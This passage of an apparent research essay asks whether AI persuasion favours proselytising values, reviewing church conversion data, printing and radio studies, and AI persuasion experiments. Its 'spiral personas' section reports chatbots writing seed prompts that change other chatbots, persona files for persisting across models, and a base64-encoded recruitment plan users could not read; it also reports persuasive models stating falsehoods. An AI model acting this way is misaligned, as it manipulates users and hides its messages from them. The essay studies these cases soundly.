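Stark also studied the Mormons, whose growth rate in the twentieth century was similar to his figure for the early Christians. Their church, The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026), reported 17,887,212 members and 78,596 full-time teaching missionaries at the end of 2025. It also reported baptising 385,490 converts during the year, the most in its history, and adding 91,835 children to its records, or about four converts for each new child.

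That comes to 4.9 converts per missionary, according to LDS Church Growth's *2025 Statistical Report* (2026), an analysis on a blog that tracks the church's figures. If we assume a missionary works 2,500 hours a year, one baptism takes about 510 hours, close to the made-up figure for Anna, who needed 500 hour-long conversations to convert one person. Missionaries may be less effective than this suggests, because ordinary members also introduce friends to the church. The church made one convert for every 45 members on its rolls.

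More missionaries have not always meant more converts. According to the blog, there were six to eight converts per missionary each year from the 1970s to the 1990s, but only 3.4 in 2022. In 2025 the number of missionaries rose by 6% and the number of converts by 25%. The blog attributes the surge mainly to people being more receptive, and less to any major change in how missionaries work. Religion News Service's *How the LDS Church is growing — and shrinking* (2026) puts more weight on heavy social-media advertising, which often features attractive young missionaries without saying which church is paying. The article's author, who belongs to the church, met a new convert who had clicked on a link to have people come and pray with her, and the people who came were Latter-day Saint missionaries.

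Both explanations could be right, since the church's totals don't separate their effects. If advertising was a large part of the cause, it had the same effect that AI has in the growth model, because it let each missionary reach more willing people with the same effort. Missionaries still had to visit people to convert them.

Many converts don't stay. The average Latter-day Saint congregation has 558 members on its rolls, but LDS Church Growth estimates that most have only 100 to 200 active ones. In the United States, the share of the population on the church's own records has stayed at around 2% for twenty years. But Religion News Service reports that only 0.9% of adults in the 2025 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, called themselves Latter-day Saints, about half the share two decades earlier. The 2025 figure is based on just 161 respondents, though it continues a long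 decline. People who grew up in the church leave as well. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that 54% of them still identify with it as adults, compared with 70% in a 2008 report from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation.

Censuses in Latin America show an even larger gap. *How Many Members Are There Really?* compares church records with the first censuses in Chile and Mexico that asked people for their specific denomination. In Chile, the church claimed 520,202 members at the end of 2001, while 103,735 people aged 15 or over identified as Latter-day Saints in the census. In Mexico, it claimed 846,931, while the census counted 205,229 aged five or over. After adjusting for the children the censuses left out, only about a quarter of recorded members seem to have identified as Latter-day Saints. Some of the others may have been believers who didn't say so because social pressure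 to identify as Catholic was strong. If a similar share of today's converts stay, each lasting member takes around 2,000 hours of missionary work, not 510.

Phillips (2006), in *Rethinking the International Expansion of Mormonism*, objected that sociologists had built theories of church growth on these membership claims without checking them. But a church can seek converts without greatly inflating its rolls. The Seventh-day Adventists claimed 524,207 members in Mexico, close to the census count of 488,945.

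The Jehovah's Witnesses count only people who actively preach as members, so their figures help show whether converts take on the duty to convert others. In Mexico they reported 542,117 members in 2000, while 1,057,736 people told the census that they were Witnesses. In Chile the figures were 67,909 and 119,455. So only 51% of the people who claimed the faith in Mexico, and 57% in Chile, actively preached, even though the religion is famous for knocking on doors. The share among adults was presumably higher, because census totals include children who are too young to preach. Still, the figures suggest that the earlier supposition that half of converts drop the duty was not too pessimistic. Knocking on doors is hard, though, and some of the others might well do their share if they only had to ask an AI assistant.

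### The view that grew without missionaries

In recent decades, more people have left Christianity, the largest religion that seeks converts, than have converted to it. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* combined surveys from 117 countries and territories that hold 92% of the world's population. The surveys asked people which religion they grew up in and which they have now, and any change between the two counted as "switching". The figures cover adults aged 18 to 54, so they describe switching over recent decades and not just from 2010 to 2020.

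| Group | Left, per 100 people who grew up in it | Joined, per 100 | Net change | Children per woman, 2010–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No religion | 7.5 | 24.2 | +16.7 | 1.7 |
| Christians | 17.1 | 5.5 | −11.6 | 2.7 |
| Buddhists | 22.1 | 12.3 | −9.8 | 1.6 |
| Muslims | about 1 | about 1 | about 0 | 3.1 |
| Hindus | about 1 | about 1 | about 0 | near the world average |

Christianity and Islam both urge believers to spread the faith, yet neither gained members overall from people changing religion. Muslims increased because they were young and had many children. Christians also had large families, but so many people left Christianity that Christians still shrank as a share of the world's population. Birth rates and switching contributed about equally to the difference between the two religions. If two groups start at the same size, and women have 3.1 children on average in one and 2.7 in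 the other, the first group's next generation will be about 15% larger. If instead one group has no net loss from switching and the other has a net loss of 11.6%, the first ends up about 13% larger.

People with no religion gained the most, although they had few children and hardly any missionaries. In Italy, more than 28 people gave up religion for every one who took it up after growing up without it, according to Pew Research Center's *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions*, which covers 36 countries. In Germany, nearly 20 people left Christianity for each one who joined. Communist governments campaigned against religion for decades, most importantly in China, so persuasion accounts for some of the world's unbelief, but those campaigns can't explain why Italians gave up religion.

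Americans who leave their childhood religion mostly describe leaving as something they came to by themselves. In *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) asked people who had left which reasons had been extremely or very important. The most common was that they had stopped believing the religion's teachings (46%), followed by it not being important in their lives (38%) and gradually drifting away (38%). These answers give little sign that people left because of a campaign to convert them, although people may not know why they changed their minds or may forget who influenced them.

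This is strong evidence against a simple version of the first premise, in which whichever view tries hardest to win converts gains the most people. It is weaker evidence against the version of the growth model in which holders can leave. "No religion" is also hardly a single view. People end up there when they leave a religion and don't join another, so the group can grow entirely because other groups lose members. But people raised without a religion have also become more likely to stay that way. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* found that 73% of Americans who grew up without a religion still had none as adults, compared with 53% in 2014.

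The worldwide figures also miss much of what missionaries achieve, because they ignore switching within a religion. A Mexican Catholic who becomes a Pentecostal is simply counted as having stayed Christian. The American study, which counts some of these moves, found that 5.7% of adults had joined nondenominational Protestant churches after growing up elsewhere, and only 1.7% had left them. Baptists did much worse, with 3.3% joining and 7.5% leaving, although evangelism is just as central to their tradition. Missionary religion sometimes does very well in other countries. In Singapore, about three people became Christians for each one who left, and in Hungary nearly twice as many people took up a religion after growing up without one as gave one up.

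### How traditions keep people without seeking converts

Judaism and Hinduism are among the oldest living religions, and for most of their history their followers have made little effort to convert outsiders. In the United States, both keep more of the people raised in them than most churches do. The same American study found that 82% of people who grew up Hindu and 76% of those who grew up Jewish still identified with that religion, compared with 70% for Protestants and 57% for Catholics. Pew Research Center's *Globally, 1 in 10 adults under 55 have left their childhood religion* (2025) reports that just 1% of Hindus worldwide have switched.

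These traditions pass from parent to child, and a person who leaves one may also lose a community, customs and a place in the family. Alper and colleagues found that among Americans who grew up Jewish and still are, 60% said liking the traditions was a major reason they stayed, and 57% mentioned the sense of community. A missionary can quickly teach an outsider a doctrine but can't give them the experience of growing up with it. Still, such traditions can grow only as fast as their families do, and Hindus have remained a stable share of the world's population.

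Some churches that do seek converts keep people by asking a lot of them. The economist Laurence Iannaccone explained how in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994). Members of a congregation produce most of its benefits for one another, by singing, giving money, visiting the sick and turning up. Half-hearted members enjoy these benefits but add little, and if there are many of them, the congregation becomes dull and committed members lose interest too. Rules about dress, diet, drink or friendship with outsiders make half-hearted membership unattractive, so people who would have contributed little stay away. Those who remain have fewer things to do outside the church and put more into it.

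Iannaccone found that members of stricter American denominations attended more services and gave more of their income. He thought a church could be too strict, because one that demands more than it gives back will drive away even its devoted members. Some of the pattern must also come from devout people choosing strict churches, which would still help those churches but would not mean that rules make people devout. Hopkins described a similar effect among early Christians, saying that fear of persecution drew them together, reduced the number of insincere followers and persuaded those who stayed that being a Christian was worthwhile.

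If Iannaccone is right, AI could weaken a doctrine by making its duties easy. A young Latter-day Saint who spends up to two years as a missionary wins a few converts, and the large sacrifice probably also binds the missionary more closely to the church. Anna only has to type one sentence, so her doctrine may win far more people but fill up with members who have never given up anything for it. If departures then rose as much as conversions, its final share would be no larger. A church could avoid this by using AI to recruit and requiring converts to prove their commitment in some other way.

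### Printing and radio

Two earlier inventions made it much cheaper to reach people, and economists have measured how each affected the spread of a zealous movement. The effects differed, and seem to have depended on who controlled the invention.

Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014) tests the old idea that the printing press helped the Reformation succeed. Cities with presses may also have been richer or more literate, which could explain why they were more likely to become Protestant. Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg developed his press. Cities closer to Mainz tended to get presses earlier for reasons unrelated to Luther, who was a child when the first printers arrived in many of them. Using only the variation in printing that distance predicts, Rubin estimated that having at least one press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points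 more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The method fails if distance from Mainz affected religion in some other way that the study did not account for.

Catholics could use presses too, and Church authorities had printed indulgences long before Luther objected to their sale. Private printers in many towns ran the presses as businesses, so no single authority could decide what they printed. The side that was keener to win over ordinary readers in their own language gained more from the presses. This is the closest historical parallel to Anna and Carla, who own the same tool but differ in how much they use it.

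But the parallel is limited, because princes and city councils often decided which religion a city would have, and they could gain church property and freedom from Rome by choosing Protestantism. The study therefore measures what governments chose as well as what people believed. The advantage also didn't last indefinitely. The Catholic Church took up printing, preaching and schooling in its own defence, and much of Europe stayed Catholic or returned to it.

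German radio in the 1930s provides a cleaner comparison, because control of it changed while the technology stayed the same. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, compared places with better and worse reception. It used differences in signal strength caused by transmitter location and terrain, which were unlikely to reflect local politics. Before 1933, the Weimar government broadcast pro-government news and largely kept the Nazis off the air. The Nazi vote grew more slowly in places where people could listen.

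Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and his party took over the broadcasts. In the election campaign a few weeks later, the effect reversed and radio helped the Nazis. It later helped them recruit party members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The Nazis were about as eager for converts in 1930 as in 1933, but their access to radio had changed, so the benefit went to whoever controlled it.

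Antisemitic radio broadcasts had the most effect in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired in places with little such history. Even a dictatorship that controlled all broadcasting was therefore limited by its listeners' existing views. An AI assistant might overcome some of that resistance by adapting what it says to each listener, which a radio speaker can't do.

AI persuasion could resemble either printing or German radio. If millions of people can direct capable assistants as they like, printing is the better guide, and zeal for spreading a view should matter a lot. If a few companies or governments decide what assistants will say, the outcome should depend more on their choices, as it did with German radio.

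### The views that nobody remembers

More than half of humanity is Christian or Muslim, and both religions tell their followers to spread the faith. Their success alone doesn't show that seeking converts works, because it leaves out groups that sought converts and failed. Hopkins notes that ancient Christian writers listed scores of heresies. Epiphanius counted eighty, Augustine eighty-eight and Filastrius of Brescia more than a hundred and fifty. Some of these groups believed that they were the true Christians, and presumably many wanted converts, but hardly anyone today could name more than a few of them.

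The surviving documents are just as selective. Hopkins estimated that there were fifty early Christian communities between AD 50 and 150. If each wrote only two letters a year, as he supposed, they wrote 10,000 in total, of which barely fifty survive. Historians therefore know most about the groups whose successors were still around to copy their writings. The Shakers are an example from better-documented times. They were celibate, like the priests in Dawkins's story, and relied on converts and adopted children to replace members who died. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have since almost disappeared.

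Religions that didn't seek converts have vanished in large numbers too, including most of the local cults of the Roman world. A proper test would list movements from the time of their founding, record how hard each tried to recruit, and follow them all. Without such a test, we can tell from history that the biggest religions tend to seek converts, but not how much seeking converts improves a movement's chances.

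A duty to convert could greatly raise a movement's chance of becoming very large and still leave that chance low. If one in 500 movements that seek converts becomes very large, compared with one in 5,000 of those that don't, nearly all movements of both kinds fail to become very large. But if the two kinds are equally common to begin with, ten of every eleven very large movements will be ones that seek converts.

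The first premise needs only this weaker sort of advantage, and the historical record is compatible with it. Tiny groups have sometimes spread across an empire through conversion, faster than birth rates alone would have allowed. But the record gives little reason to expect zealous views to keep their converts. Where most people already hold such a view, recent changes in its number of followers have depended more on how many children they have and how many of them leave than on how many people convert.

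## How well and how cheaply can AI change people's minds?

In the growth model, AI gave Anna ten times as many conversations without making any of them more likely to succeed. Older research gave little reason to expect a higher success rate. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on contact by election campaigns, and their best estimate of its effect on how Americans vote in general elections was zero. This is partly because people have to receive a message before they can accept it, as the political scientist John Zaller pointed out. Most people ignore most campaign material, and those who do pay attention usually have a view already.

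The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to persuade because they evolved ways of checking what they hear, which he calls open vigilance. He reasons that if listeners had usually lost out by believing what others told them, they would have stopped listening, and human communication could not have lasted. To check a claim, people compare it with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and weigh the reasons given. Mercier expects people who are too tired or distracted to do this to fall back on their existing beliefs. In his view, propaganda and advertising work mainly on people who were already inclined to agree, as antisemitic radio did in Germany. He also thinks many of the false beliefs that spread have little effect on what people do.

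But people exercising open vigilance can still be persuaded by good reasons, and a chatbot can produce reasons faster than anyone has ever had to assess them. If Mercier is right, AI will probably have trouble getting people to accept claims on trust, but may do better by giving reasons.

### What a short conversation can do

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, has led several of the largest experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied 76,977 adults in the UK and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to an AI instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI raised agreement by 9.4 points compared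 with a control group that had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

Of the eight strategies they tried, giving people facts and evidence was the most effective. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. This counts against one detail of Anna's story, in which the assistant infers from years of Ben's messages that he prefers personal stories to arguments. However, the models in the experiments had only a participant's first opinion, their reasons for it and a few personal details, and a friend's messages would provide far more information.

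Small groups may not be at much of a disadvantage. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, and had it choose from at least twelve candidates at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as one of OpenAI's leading models from the previous summer. Training the model that chose the replies took more than 56,000 recorded conversations, which a small sect would struggle to collect but could perhaps get from someone else. This seems to weaken Kokotajlo's expectation that big ideologies would have much better tools.

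More persuasive versions of the AI also tended to be less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of 466,769 claims as more accurate than not. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to argue from information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up produced more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth. Accuracy more likely fell because a model that needs a fact for every point runs out of good ones. Rand also pointed out, in an account of the work on AIhub, that accurate claims can mislead by omission,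 and Anna's assistant could mislead people that way.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments during real elections (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). They randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters roughly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, the AI moved opponents by around 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard a lot about both candidates. If so, AI should most easily change minds about things people have hardly considered, which could benefit a new doctrine. According to Nature Asia (2025),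 participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so these effects did not depend on hiding its purpose.

Some experiments found no advantage for chatbots. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

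Different instructions to the chatbots may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues told their chatbots to listen, build rapport and show compassion, following methods that had worked for human canvassers. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, instructions based on this kind of canvassing did worse than telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could. The methods that work best for human canvassers may work poorly for a chatbot, whose main strength is supplying a lot of information quickly.

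### Debaters and canvassers against AI

In four experiments, AI changed people's minds more than skilled human persuaders did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes these experiments, which involved 6,923 people who did not know whether they were writing to a person or an AI. The AI raised agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament of more than a thousand people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who opposed the policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after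 talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. A coaching tool showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have written in their place. After eight hours of coaching, they had improved by about one point, which could have been chance. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write at a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

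The AI was about three times as persuasive as ordinary people like Anna. If winning someone over to a doctrine worked the same way, which nobody has shown, her conversion rate would rise thirtyfold instead of tenfold. But the AI's advantage seems to come from the number of facts it can supply. That advantage may be smaller on questions like whether God exists or what people owe strangers, where there are fewer checkable facts than in public policy.

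The same experiments give some reason to doubt Mercier's optimism. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People may be good at judging whether a claim fits what they already know, but this doesn't help much if they know little about the topic and get 37 claims in 15 minutes.

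The AI also got people to donate small amounts of money. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. After each conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

### How much of the change lasts

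Most of the effect fades within months. Several of the experiments contacted participants again later, with the following results.

| Subject of the conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the AI's first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Political issues in the UK | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Election candidates | Over a month | About a third |
| Immigration policy in the United States | 5 weeks | About 57% |
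| UK policies, in the contest with debaters and canvassers | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Giving to Save the Children | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The figure for election candidates comes from a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The immigration figure comes from Chen and colleagues' three-question index. On the single question about college tuition, only about 38% of the effect remained. In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

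In the growth model's sceptic's case, a doctrine converted people ten times as fast but also lost them ten times as fast, at a rate of 2 a year, and ended up no larger. If we treat the shift in opinion as a group of converts, keeping 14% of them after ten months implies a departure rate of about 2.4 a year, so by that measure AI conversion looks like the sceptic's case.

The comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage in one respect, because each effect came from a single conversation of about 15 minutes. A church that preached to people once and never contacted them again would lose most of them too. Anna's assistant would keep writing to Ben for a year. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. The answer matters more to the argument than a few more points of immediate persuasion would, because a doctrine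 with an AI coach for every member might lose very few members.

The decay also seems to slow down. If 40% of an effect survives the first month and the same proportion survives each later month, about 0.01% is left after ten months, far less than the 14% that remained in the longest follow-up. The 40% and 14% figures come from different experiments with different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some people change their minds permanently.

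### From a survey answer to a recruit

Cheap AI persuasion favours values that tell people to spread them only if AI makes lasting changes to people's moral or religious commitments and some of those people then recruit others. A move from 40 to 54 on a survey question about housing policy does not show that either has happened. Researchers know a good deal about how AI affects survey answers, a little about how it affects moral judgements, and almost nothing about its effect on religious conversion or recruiting.

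Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant giving a name and email address to the organisation behind the petition. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Arguing from information, the best way to change opinions, was the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised the share who signed by 16 percentage points.

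The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support a cause, but the signatures it gained came mostly from people who did. This suggests that AI could also help a religion spread by getting existing members to preach, which Anna's story leaves out. Only about half the people who told the Mexican census they were Jehovah's Witnesses actively preached. Getting the other half to preach might be easier for an AI than converting strangers, and either would make the religion grow faster. But preaching to friends takes much more effort than signing a petition, which takes a minute.

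In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and a utilitarian one that judged actions by their effect on overall well-being. They had 124 people discuss twenty moral dilemmas with one or the other. Each chatbot moved people towards its own way of thinking, and the effect was large at first and moderate to large two weeks later. In a second experiment with 274 people, the increase in rule-based thinking carried over to politics. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot became less willing to support new policies on matters such as vaccination and abortion, though the chatbot had not been told to argue about those topics.

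Two weeks is a short time, and participants answered the same twenty dilemmas on each occasion. Some may have remembered what they decided with the chatbot without changing their general outlook. The effect on policy views is better evidence of a real change, but the researchers measured it in the same session as the conversations.

The other study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), had 53 people in Hong Kong, average age 23, discuss short scenarios of wrongdoing with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency on actions they had judged harshly and for strictness on those they had judged mildly. On a 9-point scale, the harsh judgements fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were at 6.8 two weeks later, while the mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate something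 again, and the chatbot always argued in that direction, so drift could explain the changes. The researchers say their checks ruled this out, but with so few participants, the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it heavily.

Researchers have paid even less attention to religious belief. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) finds that AI models treat some religions differently from others when advising people who are thinking of joining or leaving one, but it does not measure whether the advice changes anyone's faith. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to talk to an AI about religion and later checked what they believed. Religious commitment probably changes less easily than opinions about policy, because family, friends and habit support it. The Latter-day Saint missionaries' figures also suggest this.

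None of these experiments measured whether people persuaded by an AI go on to recruit others, and nobody else seems to have measured it either. A proper test would have to follow participants and their friends, and compare those friends with the friends of a control group. That would be expensive, and it would raise an ethical problem because the friends would not have agreed to take part. So there is no experimental evidence for or against the third premise, that converts inherit both the duty to spread the values and the AI tool for doing it.

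### Will the models do it?

Anna's assistant also has to agree to her request. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, from "cake is better than pie" to the claim that people should commit serious crimes. Every model agreed to argue for the harmless opinions. Some of the Claude models refused to argue for certain conspiracy theories and controversial positions, but even the cautious Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion about 30% of the time on the worst topics. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the harmful requests, and almost none after the researchers retrained it on harmful examples.

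Companies can quickly change what their models will argue for. After the researchers told Google what they had found, the rate at which the next version of Gemini would argue for extreme positions fell by more than 50 percentage points, so the exact refusal rates from 2025 are a poor guide to later models. But Anna wants her assistant to argue for an ordinary religious or moral view, not to persuade Ben to commit a crime. A company that refused such requests would be denying a large share of its customers help with something they consider good. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, models from four leading companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, argued for one side of contested political questions when instructed to.

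Asking a model to write to a friend in Anna's name for months is more questionable than asking it to argue openly, and it might refuse to impersonate her but agree to draft messages for her to send. She would then have to read and send them herself, which would limit her to a few friends at a time.

### The price of a changed mind

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. For the higher estimate, they spent $199.74 on social-media advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people wrote something to it. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and about 5 cents in computing. In their earlier experiment, talking to the chatbot had raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 5 percentage points when measured five weeks later,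 so changing one mind took about 20 conversations. At $3.68 each, those conversations cost about $74, of which only about $1 pays for the AI.

Offering people a dollar to talk lowered the figure to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, lowered it to $48.

The $100 estimate for conventional campaigning depends heavily on one assumption. An online video advertisement costs about 5 cents per viewer. Chen and colleagues assumed that it would have only 1% of the effect outside a survey that it had inside one, so changing one mind would take 2,000 viewers. That 1% was the lowest answer from the twelve experts they asked. The median answer was 14%, which would lower the cost to about $7. For the chatbot, Chen and colleagues assumed that the full effect would carry over. If it also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise from $74 to more than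 $500. They acknowledge that they may have overstated what the chatbot would achieve, and their figures don't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

Lasting persuasion also costs more. The chatbot's immediate effect on the tuition question was about 13 points. If 14% of that effect remained after ten months, as in the contest with debaters and canvassers, the cost would be about $200 for each person who still held the new opinion.

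Anna is in a much better position than a campaign because Ben already reads her messages, so she doesn't have to pay for his attention. Twenty conversations at 5 cents each would cost her $1, so even if a doctrine were a hundred times harder to pass on than an opinion about tuition, the computing would cost about $100 per convert. Her number of friends would limit her long before the cost did. A doctrine whose converts recruit their own friends avoids this limit, because every convert brings a new set of people who will listen for free. Cheap AI therefore helps such a doctrine far more than it helps a campaign that has to pay for every audience.

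### People who can walk away

In most of the experiments, researchers paid people to take part. Participants could usually leave after two exchanges, but most stayed longer, and the typical conversation in the contest with debaters lasted 14 minutes. They had set aside the time, had nothing else to read and had agreed to discuss the topic. People behave very differently outside a paid survey. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement offering a dollar for a conversation with a chatbot, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it wrote at least two messages, fewer than one in a hundred. Those 73 had chosen to respond, so they may have been more open to persuasion than the rest. Even so, they seemed less willing to engage than participants from the paid survey site.

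Chen and colleagues estimated that if the same advertisement reached 130 million American adults, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and change about 57,000 minds. That could decide a close election, but it is a tiny share of the population. About 99% of those adults would ignore the advertisement and never hear the AI's case, so making the AI ten times as persuasive would not affect them.

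People may also object to the attempt itself. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and the UK to imagine that a campaign contacted them through a person or a chatbot, and found a penalty both for trying to persuade and for using AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that an AI persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) finds that a warning before the conversation helps people resist.

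Just knowing that the other party is an AI seems to matter much less. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a person or said it was an AI. Together, these results are roughly what Mercier would expect, since people become more careful when they have a reason to question the speaker's motives. Ben would have such a reason if he learned that Anna had told an AI to convert him, but not while he thinks he is hearing from a friend who cares about him.

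A friend's message is much harder to ignore than an advertisement, so the low response to a stranger's chatbot probably understates what Anna's assistant could do. But the experiments paired strangers, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Ben might listen to Anna mainly because she is his friend. He might also notice if she starts sending 300-word replies within a second. If the assistant has to write like her to avoid suspicion, it loses the speed and length that made AI more persuasive than the debaters, and its main remaining advantage is that it can keep writing to him indefinitely.

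## Are people already using AI to win converts who then do the same?

No experiment has tested whether people persuaded by an AI go on to recruit others, so the evidence has to come from what people have done outside experiments. In a complete case, someone would adopt a view that tells them to spread it, use AI to recruit, and win a convert who then also uses AI to recruit. The growth model depends on that last step, which ordinary advertising lacks.

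### The spiral personas

The closest thing to a complete case began in the spring of 2025, when some ChatGPT users announced on Reddit that their chatbot had woken up. Their posts used strikingly similar language about spirals, recursion and an inner flame. Adele Lopez, an independent AI safety researcher, called the characters these chatbots were playing "Spiral Personas" in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and did so by hand so that an AI assistant couldn't distort the findings.

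Her typical case runs from April to August 2025, though she says the timing varied a lot. In April, a user reports that their AI, nearly always GPT-4o (then one of ChatGPT's main models), has "awakened". In May, the user introduces the persona to others in a post with a few lines of their own and then a long manifesto from the chatbot. The user's earlier interests fade from the account, and the user starts calling themselves and their AI a "dyad". In June, the pair begins a project. By July, the chatbot is writing almost every comment, and some users paste replies back and forth so that two chatbots can talk to each other. In August, the activity dies down.

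The projects make this relevant to Anna and Ben. Some users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. When Lopez tried a few, they worked about half the time, even on the newer GPT-5. Others made "spores", longer files that define a particular persona so that it can continue in a new chat or on a different company's model. Users also founded online communities, published manifestos and campaigned for AI rights. *Parasitic AI*, an article Lopez wrote for the non-profit CivAI in March 2026, estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project of some kind, including projects not meant to recruit anyone.

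Two users' chatbots produced a recruitment plan after switching to base64, a standard way of encoding text that people can't read at a glance, so the users probably didn't know what they were posting. Lopez decoded the messages and found a schedule of three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two longer articles a week. New recruits would get a one-page introduction and a first task, which was to paste a seed prompt into several AI systems and report what happened. The plan would have had each recruit start recruiting immediately, but Lopez doesn't report that anyone followed it.

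The spiral personas differ from Anna's case in two ways. Anna's assistant writes to Ben, whereas a seed changes how Ben's own chatbot behaves, and the chatbot then tries to persuade him. Kokotajlo's list of persuasion tools included inputs that make another AI change sides, and a seed is a crude version of one. Anna also starts with a doctrine and asks for help spreading it, but most of these users apparently had no such doctrine until they had talked to the chatbot for a long time.

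### What public posts leave out

Lopez could only find people who posted, and they are more likely than others to be spreading something. The 30% figure is therefore probably too high for everyone who had such a persona, since many may have told nobody. She also chose cases that resembled a pattern she had noticed, which makes the pattern look more uniform than it may have been. The chatbots wrote most of the text (one user joked that people were "being used as copy and paste bots"), so the posts are poor evidence of what the humans believed.

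A reader of Lopez's post pressed this last point. The reader imagined an account of Christianity that describes it as an unusual kind of text that makes its hosts build large halls and read it aloud to each other, but never mentions that Christians think it is true. The reader argued that if users sincerely believed a suffering mind needed their help, posting strange texts for it would be misguided altruism and not mysterious. Lopez replied that most of them seemed to take the ideas at least somewhat seriously. She thought they acted out of altruism and also out of self-importance, which the AI had encouraged.

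The reader's explanation makes the case more relevant to the argument because it closely resembles Hofstadter's two-claim system, with compassion for the chatbot drawing people in.

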